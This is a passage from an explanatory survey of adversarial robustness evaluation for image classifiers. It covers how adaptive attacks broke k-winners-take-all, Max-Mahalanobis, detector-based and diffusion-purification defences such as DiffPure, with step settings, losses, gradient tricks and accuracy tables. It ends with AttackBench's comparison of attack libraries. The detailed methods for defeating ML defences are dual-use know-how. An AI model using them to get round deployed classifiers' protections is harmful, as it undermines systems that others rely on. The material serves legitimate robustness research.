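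Habibi and colleagues ran further attacks as a check. Accuracy was 81.81% under Square Attack, higher than under the gradient attacks, which is normal when gradients are useful. But PGD examples made on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reduced the oscillator network's accuracy to 70.59%. This was six points lower than under the white-box attack, the same sign of gradient masking that Dhillon and Carlini had noticed with SAP. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. They still give 76.63% as their headline result, although their own experiments show that the network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%.

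## Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also published an adaptive attack on it. Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry tested how good those attacks were by writing a new attack for each of thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The new attacks weakened all thirteen defences.

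Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they picked, so they did not leave out any that survived. But they picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the failure of all thirteen does not show how often published defences fail in general. The researchers who proposed twelve of the thirteen defences replied and confirmed the results.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* states that almost all of the thirteen papers it examined had included adaptive attacks. This is a slight overstatement, because it describes four of them as having no adaptive test, or no explicit one. In the other nine, researchers had followed the standard advice and still overestimated how robust their defences were.

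### Known tools, badly used

The 2018 study of obfuscated gradients introduced BPDA to break the defences it examined. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and they concluded that the problem was how researchers used the existing ones. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed.

ME-Net, for example, drops pixels at random and rebuilds the image from the rest. Its inventors attacked it using BPDA with the identity function, which had worked on similar image-cleaning defences. They repeated the attack from several random starts but did not average the gradient over the random choice of pixels. Averaging over 40 choices at every step reduced accuracy under attack from 35% to 15%. For a version with adversarial training, it reduced accuracy from 50% to 32%, which is less than the same architecture achieves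 with adversarial training alone (over 40%). The inventors had probably trained that version on adversarial examples too weak to make it much more robust.

Mixup inference blends each input with random images and averages the model's scores over the blends. To account for the randomness, its inventors ran several complete attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, but if each attack has failed, their average will probably fail too. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients within each step of the attack, which reduced accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%. The same network has 42.5% accuracy without the blending, so the defence added at most 1.4 points.

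Sometimes the attack only needed better settings. The original evaluation of an ensemble defence, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, used PGD with ten steps of ε/10. Starting from the original image, this attack reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and running the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%. Another attack, which starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves back towards the original, then fooled the model on all the remaining images.

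The table gives results on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ budgets for eight of the defences.

| Defence | ε | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Smoothed gradient estimate |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% | Loss based on the model's decision rule |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Numerically unstable steps removed |
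| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48% | 0% | Larger steps, more of them, and a second attack |
| EMPIR | 0.1 before, 0.031 after | 13.5% | 1.5% | More steps, on averaged probabilities |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | 57% | 43.9% | Gradients averaged within each step |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% | Gradients averaged over random pixel choices |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 30% | 11% | Loss aimed at one class at a time |

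The original paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing, so the attack must have been failing. Its authors misread the results, citing the fall in accuracy at larger ε as evidence of genuine robustness.

### k-winners-take-all under successive attacks

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to destroy the gradient, whereas most defences with unhelpful gradients have them by accident. They replaced the usual activation function, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their replacement, k-WTA, keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The designer chooses a fraction γ, and k is γ times the number of values in the layer, rounded down. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 1,000 values keeps 100.

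Suppose a layer produces 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.20, and k is 2. The function keeps 0.90 and 0.50. If a tiny change to the input swaps the middle two values, it keeps the first and third instead. If the next layer multiplies the second value by 2 and the third by −3, their joint contribution jumps from 2 × 0.50 = 1.00 to −3 × 0.50 = −1.50. ReLU keeps both values before and after the swap, so their contribution moves only from −0.47 to −0.52.

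Such jumps in an early layer change which units win in later ones. Between jumps the network is linear, so its gradient describes only one small piece of the input space. Xiao and colleagues proved, for a layer with random weights, that these pieces get smaller as the layer gets wider. Training still works because the jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the input does. They also expected BPDA to fail, since they knew of no smooth approximation of k-WTA and the error of any approximation would build up from layer to layer.

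They tested their networks with library attacks from Foolbox, including PGD with 40 steps. An adversarially trained DenseNet-121, a common image classifier, kept 52.4% accuracy at ε = 0.031, compared with 46.3% for the same network with ReLU. A smaller network, ResNet-18, kept 50.7%, compared with 43.6% with ReLU.

Xiao and colleagues knew that a transferred attack can beat a white-box one when a model masks its gradients, so they made adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the ResNet-18 and replayed them on their own network. It kept 67.2% accuracy, well above its white-box figure, which they took as a good sign. But Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robustness. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of attacks that do not use the model's gradients, similarly criticises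 Xiao and colleagues for not considering an attacker who has the training data and can also query the model.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a released DenseNet-121 with k-WTA. The network classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly, slightly below the 81.6% in the original paper, so it may not be exactly the same trained network.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FAB | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
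| APGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four, image by image | 18.50% |

FAB did not fool the model on any image, probably because the gradient stops being valid long before the decision boundary. Square Attack needs no gradient, so the jumps affect it much less.

It had still not converged. Croce and Hein reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images, using ten random starts with 10,000 queries each. Croce and colleagues used 30 starts and got 7.40%, which led them to add a warning to AutoAttack. The two figures agree within sampling error, about 1.2 points for 500 images.

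Tramèr and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained ResNet-18. They began with 400 steps of PGD, ten times as many as Xiao and colleagues had used, but the loss jumped up and down without a trend, and the attack seemed to find its adversarial examples by luck. They then moved an image in a random direction by at most 0.1% of the pixel range and found that the model's output jumped between levels even over that distance. The PGD steps in the original evaluation were 0.003, three times as long, so the gradient at the start of a step was a poor predictor of the loss at the end.

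Their final attack estimated the slope of the loss over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, it sampled 20,000 points around the current image, using random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. Accuracy fell to 0.16%. On a k-WTA network without adversarial training, it fell from 13.1% to 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues describe this attack inconsistently, which matters to anyone who wants to copy it. Their summary says they used finite differences, which compare the loss at nearby points, but their printed formula averages the gradients at those points. The two methods can give different answers on a function with jumps. In the earlier rounding example, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so averaging it over any number of points gives zero, while finite differences detect the jump. The printed formula is probably a misprint, because it also divides by the size of the noise, which makes sense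 only for finite differences. *Beware the Black-Box* seems to have followed the formula, since it describes the attack as a white-box method with averaging and says that nobody had yet tried a query-based one.

| Test | Network | ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | 0.031 | 52.4% |
| AutoAttack | DenseNet-121 | 0.031 | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 30 starts | DenseNet-121 | 0.031 | 7.40% |
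| Xiao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.031 | 50.7% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 0.16% |

The two tests used almost the same budget but different networks, so the fall from 7.40% to 0.16% cannot be attributed entirely to the better attack. However, the networks had similar accuracy in the original tests, and nothing suggests that the DenseNet-121 would have withstood the final attack. That attack also takes a lot of computation, with two million evaluations per image.

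Adversarial training gave the ReLU version of the ResNet-18 about 44% accuracy under the original attacks. The k-WTA version had the same kind of training but ended with almost no accuracy under attack. Its training examples came from eight steps of PGD, which could rarely find the network's real weaknesses.

### Losses that reward the wrong change

An attack can follow a correct gradient and still fail because its loss does not suit the defence. The Max-Mahalanobis defence gives each class a fixed target vector. The network maps each image to a vector and predicts the class whose target is nearest. Its inventors attacked it with cross-entropy, using the negative distances as logits. The highest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, a gap so large that cross-entropy is almost flat.

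Dividing the logits by a constant reduced the accuracy of the defence by Pang and colleagues only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and moved the image's vector directly towards the target of each wrong class in turn, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. AutoAttack's DLR loss had reduced the same defence's accuracy to zero, so an automatic test could correct this fault too.

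The cross-entropy loss was hard to raise. Other losses are easy to raise, but a higher value doesn't always mean a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues call such losses inconsistent. An attack that uses one can fail even if it finds the highest possible value.

Asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, trains one detector per class to give high scores to genuine members of that class and low scores to altered images from other classes. In one version, the model predicts the class with the highest score and rejects the input if that score is too low. The method's inventors attacked this version by raising the highest score among the wrong classes.

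Suppose there are three classes, and the correct one scores 4 while the others score 1 and 0, giving a loss of 1. One change to the image adds 3 to every score, so the scores become 7, 4 and 3. The loss rises to 4, but the prediction stays correct. Another change gives scores of 2, 3 and 0, which makes the prediction wrong but raises the loss only to 3. Maximising this loss therefore selects the first change.

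Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time and maximised its score minus the highest of the other scores. For the class that began at 1, this loss starts at 1 − 4 = −3, stays at −3 after the first change and rises to 1 after the second. Once the chosen class was ahead, they raised its score further so that the model would not reject the image. The attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training.

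The 30% and 11% in the table are for another version, in which a separate classifier makes the prediction and only the detector for the predicted class checks it. The attack in the original evaluation raised the highest score among all the wrong classes, but that score might come from a detector that is not used because the classifier predicted a different class.

Neither version's accuracy fell to zero. Tramèr and colleagues stopped there because the defence is simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. Another reason was that doubling the number of steps to 200 and adding ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. Some of the defence's robustness is therefore probably real, although no attack can prove that.

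### Attacks on detectors

When a defence includes a detector, the attacker must alter the input so that it both fools the classifier and avoids detection. *The Odds are Odd* adds random noise to an input and measures how much this reduces the predicted class's lead over each other class. It flags the input as adversarial if the reduction is large. The invented numbers below show why this catches standard attacks, assuming that the detector rejects any input with a reduction greater than 3.

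| Input | Lead | Average lead with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| PGD example | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Carlini–Wagner example | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |
| PGD example averaged over noise | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Example with copied logits | 10 | 8 | 2 |

PGD raises its loss as far as it can, so the wrong class ends up with an abnormally large lead. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction again. The defence's original evaluation also included PGD with EOT, which makes the lead more robust to noise, but the lead is still abnormally large before noise is added.

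Tramèr and colleagues chose a genuine image from another class and changed the input until its logits matched that image's, which gave the top logit a normal lead. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the examples, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. Applying EOT to this loss reduced detection to zero, compared with the 71.4% that the defence's inventors had reported, and the detector flagged unaltered images more often than adversarial ones. The inventors had been right to use EOT but had combined it with the wrong loss.

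The attack may not work on adversarially trained classifiers, which make it hard to match the logits of another class. Tramèr and colleagues therefore left open how well the detector would perform with such a classifier.

A related detector, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, rejects an input if noise changes the model's output too much or if gradient descent needs too many steps to change the prediction. Its inventors had attacked it with a sum of four losses, two of them not differentiable, and gave only the first a weight of its own. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this first term dominated the rest. They dropped the combined loss and instead made a high-confidence adversarial example, then searched the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both tests. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the examples.

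### Advice for writing an attack

The study lists several themes that recur across the thirteen defences. Put as advice to an evaluator, they are:

1. Start with plain gradient descent on the simplest loss that might work, and add a part only after finding out why the simpler attack failed. Treat BPDA as a last resort.
2. Attack the whole defence if gradients can pass through it. One defence compressed images with a Fourier-type transform, and its inventors had never attacked the compression and the classifier together. Rewriting the compression in a library that computes gradients automatically was enough. The attack then needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.
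3. In a complicated defence, look for the part that decides the outcome. One generative classifier computed four terms for each class, but only one differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy below 5%.
4. Choose a goal that makes the loss simple, such as one wrong class at a time or the logits of a real image.
5. Check that the loss is consistent.
6. Try several kinds of attack, including ones without gradients, and run each until further steps stop helping. Three variants of PGD count as roughly one attack.
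7. If the defence includes adversarial training, use a strong adaptive attack to make the training examples.

These are not strict rules, and Tramèr and colleagues knowingly broke the fifth when they attacked EMPIR. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, so an attacker has to fool only two. The attack used a loss based on the average of all three networks' probabilities, which can waste effort on fooling the third, but it still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. An inconsistent loss does no harm if the attack succeeds, but if the attack fails, the evaluator cannot tell whether the defence or the loss was responsible.

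### The claim that nobody can automate this

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people must design them by hand for each defence. They also ask researchers not to reuse the thirteen attacks as templates. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. For example, k-WTA stops attacks that follow the gradient.

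As evidence, they note that AutoAttack had been tested on four of the same defences and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. They also note that it cannot run directly on detectors. The point about detectors is sound, but the first is weaker than it looks, because k-WTA is the only clear example of partial success in Croce and Hein's published results. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0% on both the ensemble defence and the Max-Mahalanobis defence. On ME-Net with adversarial training, it reduced accuracy to 26.3%, lower than the 32% from the hand-made attack, although the two groups may have tested different copies of the model.

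The argument about fragile defences also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because it rules out a fixed attack that works on every defence but not a program that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it. In 2020 only people could do that work, but researchers have since tested whether AI agents can.

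## Diffusion purification: when the computed gradient is wrong

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build a defence called DiffPure, which works in three stages:

1. Add random noise to the image, enough to drown out an adversarial perturbation.
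2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model, in about a hundred steps on CIFAR-10.
3. Classify the cleaned image with an ordinary network.

Two earlier defences, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, used the same approach with weaker generative models. The classifier needs no retraining, and the defence does not depend on the kind of attack.

The noisy image is √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the time t goes from 0 to 1. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues stop adding noise at t = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule α is then about 0.9, so each pixel keeps about 95% of its value and receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. This standard deviation is about five times the size of a perturbation of 8/255. Nie and colleagues proved that the more noise they add, the more alike the distributions of clean and adversarial images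 become. But too much noise also removes what the classifier needs to recognise the image. The proof does not show whether an attacker can steer the denoising.

DiffPure is random because it draws new noise at the start and at every denoising step, and very deep because each step runs a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass reaches them, so a hundred steps need about a hundred times the memory of one. RobustBench does not accept random defences, so evaluators had to find their own way of computing the gradient.

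### Four ways to get the gradient

The method that needs the least computation is BPDA with the identity function replacing the whole purifier in the backward pass. It needs no memory for backpropagating through the diffusion model, but the resulting gradient leaves out how the purifier's output changes with its input.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method. It treats denoising as a continuous path described by a differential equation, and finds the gradient by solving a second equation from the cleaned image back to the noisy one. It reconstructs the images along the path instead of storing them, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps. The gradient is correct in theory, but a numerical solver does not retrace the path exactly.

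Suppose one step turns x into x − 0.5x², so that 1.2 becomes 0.48. To reverse the step, a simple solver calculates the change from 0.48 and gets 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.48², or about 0.60, instead of 1.2. The slope of the step is 1 − x, which is −0.2 at the true input but 0.40 at the reconstructed one. An ℓ∞ attack would therefore move the pixel the wrong way. DiffPure's steps are much smaller than this, but errors can build up over a hundred of them.

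Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, shortened the process instead. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker might take ten steps where the defence takes a hundred. Ordinary backpropagation through ten steps fits in memory. It gives the exact gradient of this shorter version, called the surrogate process, which differs slightly from the real defence. The attacker then tests the finished image on the real defence. Using a stand-in on both the forward and backward passes had failed against PixelDefend, but the surrogate process uses the same diffusion model as the defence with larger steps, so it behaves much more like the real defence.

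Checkpointing computes the gradient of the real defence by repeating some of the work:

1. Run the purification and save only the image after each step.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image.
3. Take the saved image from before the last step, run that step again with all its intermediate results, and carry the gradient back through it.
4. Discard those results and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the noisy image.

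A hundred saved CIFAR-10 images take up only about 1.2 megabytes.

| Method | What it approximates | Memory | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | The purifier's slope, taken as 1 | Classifier only | None |
| Adjoint | The images along the path | Constant | A second equation to solve |
| Surrogate | The defence, with fewer steps | Grows with the shorter process | Less than a full backward pass |
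| Checkpointing | Nothing, if coded correctly | One step, plus the saved images | One more forward run |

### DiffPure's accuracy in four evaluations

Two later evaluations used forms of checkpointing. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that evaluators should run a random defence several times on each image. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then found coding errors in earlier gradient computations. All four groups assumed a white-box attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

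| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack steps | Draws per step (EOT) | Images | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 20 | 512 | One run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 200 | 20 | 512 | One run | 46.84% |
| Wang and colleagues | Checkpointed, through one of the ten draws | 150 | 10 | 512 | Average of ten runs | 42.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | Same | 150 | 10 | 512 | All ten runs must be right | 22.66% |
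| Kassis and colleagues | Checkpointed | 10 | 128 | 256 | One run | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Checkpointed | 100 | 10 | 256 | All ten runs must be right | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Checkpointed | 100 | 10 | 256 | Majority of ten runs | 39.45% |

The one-run results are for a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and the others for the larger WideResNet-70-16.

The samples are small because the attacks are slow. On an A100 graphics processor, one attack step with ten draws takes Kassis and colleagues about 17 seconds per image, so 100 steps take 28 minutes. Attacking 256 images takes five days, or less if the attack succeeds early on some of them, and the full test set of 10,000 images would take more than six months. With 256 images, a result near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

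### What a better gradient changed

DiffPure's original accuracy of 70.64% under the adjoint attack was more than five points above that of the best adversarially trained model with the same architecture and no extra training data. BPDA, the other attack Nie and colleagues tried, was weaker and left accuracy at 81.40%. When they made the denoising steps deterministic, accuracy under the adjoint attack was only 39.86%, although accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. They took this as a sign that randomness protects the model, but an attack poorly suited to randomness would have produced the same pattern.

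Lee and Kim then compared two kinds of gradient in PGD attacks on DiffPure. DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy with adjoint gradients but 46.84% with surrogate gradients, far below the adversarially trained models it had seemed to beat. Because the scoring was the same, the 27.5-point difference comes from the gradient.

Other evaluations with one run per image found similar accuracy. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a related defence, reports 45.83% accuracy for DiffPure under full gradients, and Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05%. These figures are within sampling error of Lee and Kim's, so the exact gradient showed no advantage over the surrogate under this scoring. But Kassis and colleagues ran only ten attack steps, and more steps might have lowered their figure.

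AutoAttack did worse than plain PGD here, even with surrogate gradients, and left accuracy at 63.60%. One reason may be that, by default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, instead of its best attempt, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) describe in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Against a randomised defence, that best attempt might well have succeeded on the next run. By contrast, *DiffAttack* (2023) describes an attack that keeps changing images after the model has misclassified them, to push them further from the decision boundary.

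### One run, ten runs or a majority vote

Wang and colleagues point out that someone trying to get past a login protected by a random defence needs only one error and can submit the same image again. They therefore count an image as robust only if all ten runs are correct. Kassis and colleagues propose that the defender should instead classify ten cleaned copies and take a majority vote. The choice matters a great deal, as this calculation for independent runs shows (a tied vote counts as correct):

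| Chance of an error on each run | Correct on one run | Correct on all ten | Correct by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 62% |

Requiring all ten runs to be correct lowers accuracy even without an attack. On unaltered images, Wang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 90.98% for DiffPure, but only 76.56% when all ten runs had to be correct. If errors had been equally likely on every image, the second figure would have been about 39%, so some images must fail much more often than others. Kassis and colleagues report a single-run accuracy of 89.06% on unaltered images alongside their 17.19%, so part of the gap comes from the scoring rather than the attack.

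Both groups also score the runs at every step of the attack. Wang and colleagues keep the lowest score from any step, and Kassis and colleagues stop at the first success. With ten runs at each of 100 steps, an image may have to survive 1,000 runs. If each run had an independent 1% chance of error, the image would survive ten runs about 90% of the time but would almost never survive 1,000. An attacker who finds an error this way cannot rely on it recurring at the login, because the defence draws new noise there.

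Scoring the finished images on fresh runs would be fairer. Kassis and colleagues did this in another test on the same classifier, with 20 new runs per image, and DiffPure kept 35.16% accuracy. That is about twice the 17.19%, even though 20 runs are a harder test than ten. This attack had only 20 steps, which may explain some of the difference.

### Averaging gradients that disagree

Wang and colleagues also questioned whether EOT suits diffusion purification. Suppose raising a pixel's value would fool the classifier on half of the runs and lowering it would do so on the other half. The average gradient is zero, although either change would work half the time. Their attack, DiffHammer, estimates which runs share a weakness and gives those more weight. To save time, it combines the classifier's gradients from all ten runs and sends the result back through one purification.

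Under the average score, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% for PGD with EOT. Kassis and colleagues got mixed results when they rebuilt the attack with their own gradient code, though they concluded that it had no advantage over ordinary averaging. Against DiffPure, with all ten runs required to be right, accuracy was 10.16% under DiffHammer and 17.19% under ordinary averaging. That gap is 18 images out of 256, more than two standard errors, although they attribute such gaps to chance. Under majority voting, the two attacks differed by three images. Against GDMP, a related defence that uses the original image to guide the denoising, DiffHammer was clearly the weaker attack under majority voting, leaving accuracy at 25.39%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary averaging.

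### Exact gradients that were not exact

Checkpointing gives the right gradient only if each repeated step matches the original one. Kassis and colleagues found several ways in which the code can go wrong:

- **Rounding of the time.** A common solver library converts the time into PyTorch's number format. If the code for the repeated steps uses ordinary Python numbers, the two clocks drift apart and the diffusion model receives slightly different times.
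- **Mismatched steps.** In the DiffHammer code, the forward pass took small steps, but the backward pass applied larger ones to the images saved from it. The gradient therefore belonged to neither the full process nor the surrogate.
- **Missing paths.** In a guided defence such as GDMP, the input affects the result at every denoising step as well as at the start. Basic checkpointing follows only the path from the start.
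- **New random numbers.** If the guidance is itself random, the repeated steps must reuse the original noise.

They measured a relative gradient error of 100% from rounding on one image at DiffPure's usual setting, and inferred that the faulty gradient was almost at right angles to the correct one. This doesn't follow, because a gradient that points in exactly the right direction but is twice as long also has an error of 100%. That error would not affect an ℓ∞ attack that uses only the gradient's signs.

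A comparison of robust accuracies is better evidence. Liu and colleagues (not the group behind A³) had also attacked DiffPure with checkpointed gradients. They scored each finished image on 20 runs and measured an accuracy of 56.25%. Kassis and colleagues repeated this test with their own gradient code and got 30.86%. The scoring and the type of classifier were the same, so faulty gradients are the most likely explanation for most of the difference.

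Kassis and colleagues list 36.91% as Wang and colleagues' result for an ordinary full-gradient attack on DiffPure with all ten runs required to be right. In Wang and colleagues' paper, 36.91% is the figure for GDMP and 31.05% is the figure for DiffPure, so the two figures seem to have been swapped. The fall to 17.19% is therefore about 14 points, not 20. The two groups may also have attacked slightly different defences, because Wang and colleagues describe denoising steps of 0.005, five times as large as those Kassis and colleagues give for DiffPure.

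Kassis and colleagues also compared the surrogate with their exact gradients under majority voting. DiffPure kept 43.75% accuracy with the surrogate and 39.45% with exact gradients, a difference of 11 images out of 256. This is modest evidence that exact gradients are better, though they call it unequivocal proof. For DiffPure, a correctly coded surrogate is a reasonable choice when memory is limited.

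For a guided defence, a missing gradient path can invalidate the whole evaluation. MimicDiffusion generates its cleaned image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so all of the attacker's gradient must pass through the guidance. That guidance is itself a gradient, and automatic differentiation software does not differentiate a gradient again unless the user asks for it. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing path and measured 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 runs. A majority vote usually favours the defence, so the scoring cannot explain the drop.

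Kassis and colleagues also present a theorem to explain why purification fails. Their notation has the attack changing the diffusion model's weights, but the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. The theorem amounts to the observation that an attacker with the right gradient can influence which image the purifier produces. Experiments are needed to determine how often this leads to a misclassification.

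Their most damaging result is for a different threat model. They replaced the ℓ∞ limit with a limit on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, and made smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels. These changes survive the added noise better than isolated pixel changes. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ results, because the attacker may change individual pixels by more than 8/255.

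### Does purification improve the model behind it?

DiffPure is one of a group of defences that run an optimisation or another iterative process for each input, either to clean it or to adjust the model. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-evaluated nine of them and compared each with its base model, the same classifier without the defence. They used a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255.

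| Defence | Before re-evaluation | After | Base model | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive denoising purification (ADP) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Learned purification (Qian and colleagues) | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
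| Contrastive purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Stable neural ODE | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hedge defence | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |

Only four of the nine defences improved on their base model, and those four base models had almost no robustness. Of the five defences with a robust base model, one left its robustness unchanged and four reduced it. Some of those losses are only one or two points on about 1,000 images, so they may be due to chance.

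The anti-adversary defence could not have improved robustness, because it adjusts the input to raise the classifier's confidence in the answer it has already given, leaving that answer unchanged. The higher confidence flattens the loss, so attacks that follow the loss gradient get stuck. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, and found the same accuracy with and without the defence.

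AutoAttack returns the original image unaltered when its attack fails, and this misled the developers of two other defences. They attacked the base model and tested the defended model on the resulting images, but because the base model was already robust, most of those images were clean. The stable neural ODE had 60.9% accuracy on this test. Its accuracy fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead used the perturbations that APGD had found, including those that had failed to fool the base model.

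ADP is the defence most similar to DiffPure. It adds noise, removes it with a trained network and averages the predictions over ten repetitions. Its inventors had attacked it with BPDA, although every part of it is differentiable. Croce and colleagues computed the gradient directly and averaged it over 200 draws at each of only ten steps, which halved the accuracy. Lee and Kim later measured almost the same accuracy, 33.48%.

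DiffPure, too, adds real robustness to an ordinary classifier, but it does not seem to help one that is already adversarially trained. Wang and colleagues placed it in front of two such models, which had 60.0% and 53.1% accuracy without it. With DiffPure, accuracy under their strongest attacks averaged 51.75% and 49.27% over ten runs. Nie and colleagues had reported gains from this combination but measured them with adjoint gradients.

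### Evaluations of newer defences

Researchers still propose diffusion purifiers, such as *NADD* (2026), but have not agreed on how to test them. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that researchers debate how to treat randomness.

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) tests its proposed defence with surrogate gradients in every experiment. It justifies this by citing Lee and Kim's finding that the surrogate is a greater threat than the alternative. But for DiffPure, Lee and Kim had compared the surrogate with the adjoint method and BPDA, not with exact gradients. They recommended using PGD with EOT and backpropagating through the whole defence, with the surrogate only if memory does not allow this. Checkpointing has since removed most of the memory problem, so an evaluator in 2026 can run the attack with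 both exact and surrogate gradients and report the lower accuracy.

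## AttackBench: the same attack in six libraries

A defence's reported accuracy can depend on which library supplied the attack code, even when the attack is standard and its gradients are exact. Carlini had found this when he compared DEEPSEC's FGSM with the version in CleverHans. AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues presented at AAAI 2025, makes the same kind of comparison for 20 attacks. The code comes from six libraries (AdvLib, ART, CleverHans, DeepRobust, Foolbox and Torchattacks) and, where available, from the attacks' inventors.

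The benchmark covers 102 implementations: 6 for the ℓ0 norm, 21 for ℓ1 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes), 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞. Code that works under two norms counts twice. Cinà and colleagues ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks. That makes 510 + 140 = 650 experiments, although the paper gives a total of 815.

Each dataset has one undefended network. The other ImageNet networks were adversarially trained. The defended CIFAR-10 networks include an adversarially trained one and a k-winners-take-all network, which Cinà and colleagues chose because it masks its gradients.

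### An equal allowance of passes

Attacks are hard to compare by their number of steps because some steps take more work than others. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020), an earlier benchmark, drew similar curves of accuracy against ε and gave white-box attacks 20 iterations at each ε. But one attack may need two passes through the model per iteration while another needs four, and some attacks restart or tune their own settings.

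AttackBench therefore limits each attack to a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, so an attack that uses one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. The benchmark wraps the model in an object that counts the passes. After the 2,000th, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack keeps running without an error but makes no further progress.

The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change the attack has tried. Some library attacks return the last point they reach, even if an earlier one was better. AttackBench corrects this for every attack it tests, so an attack can perform better in AttackBench than when a user calls the same library directly.

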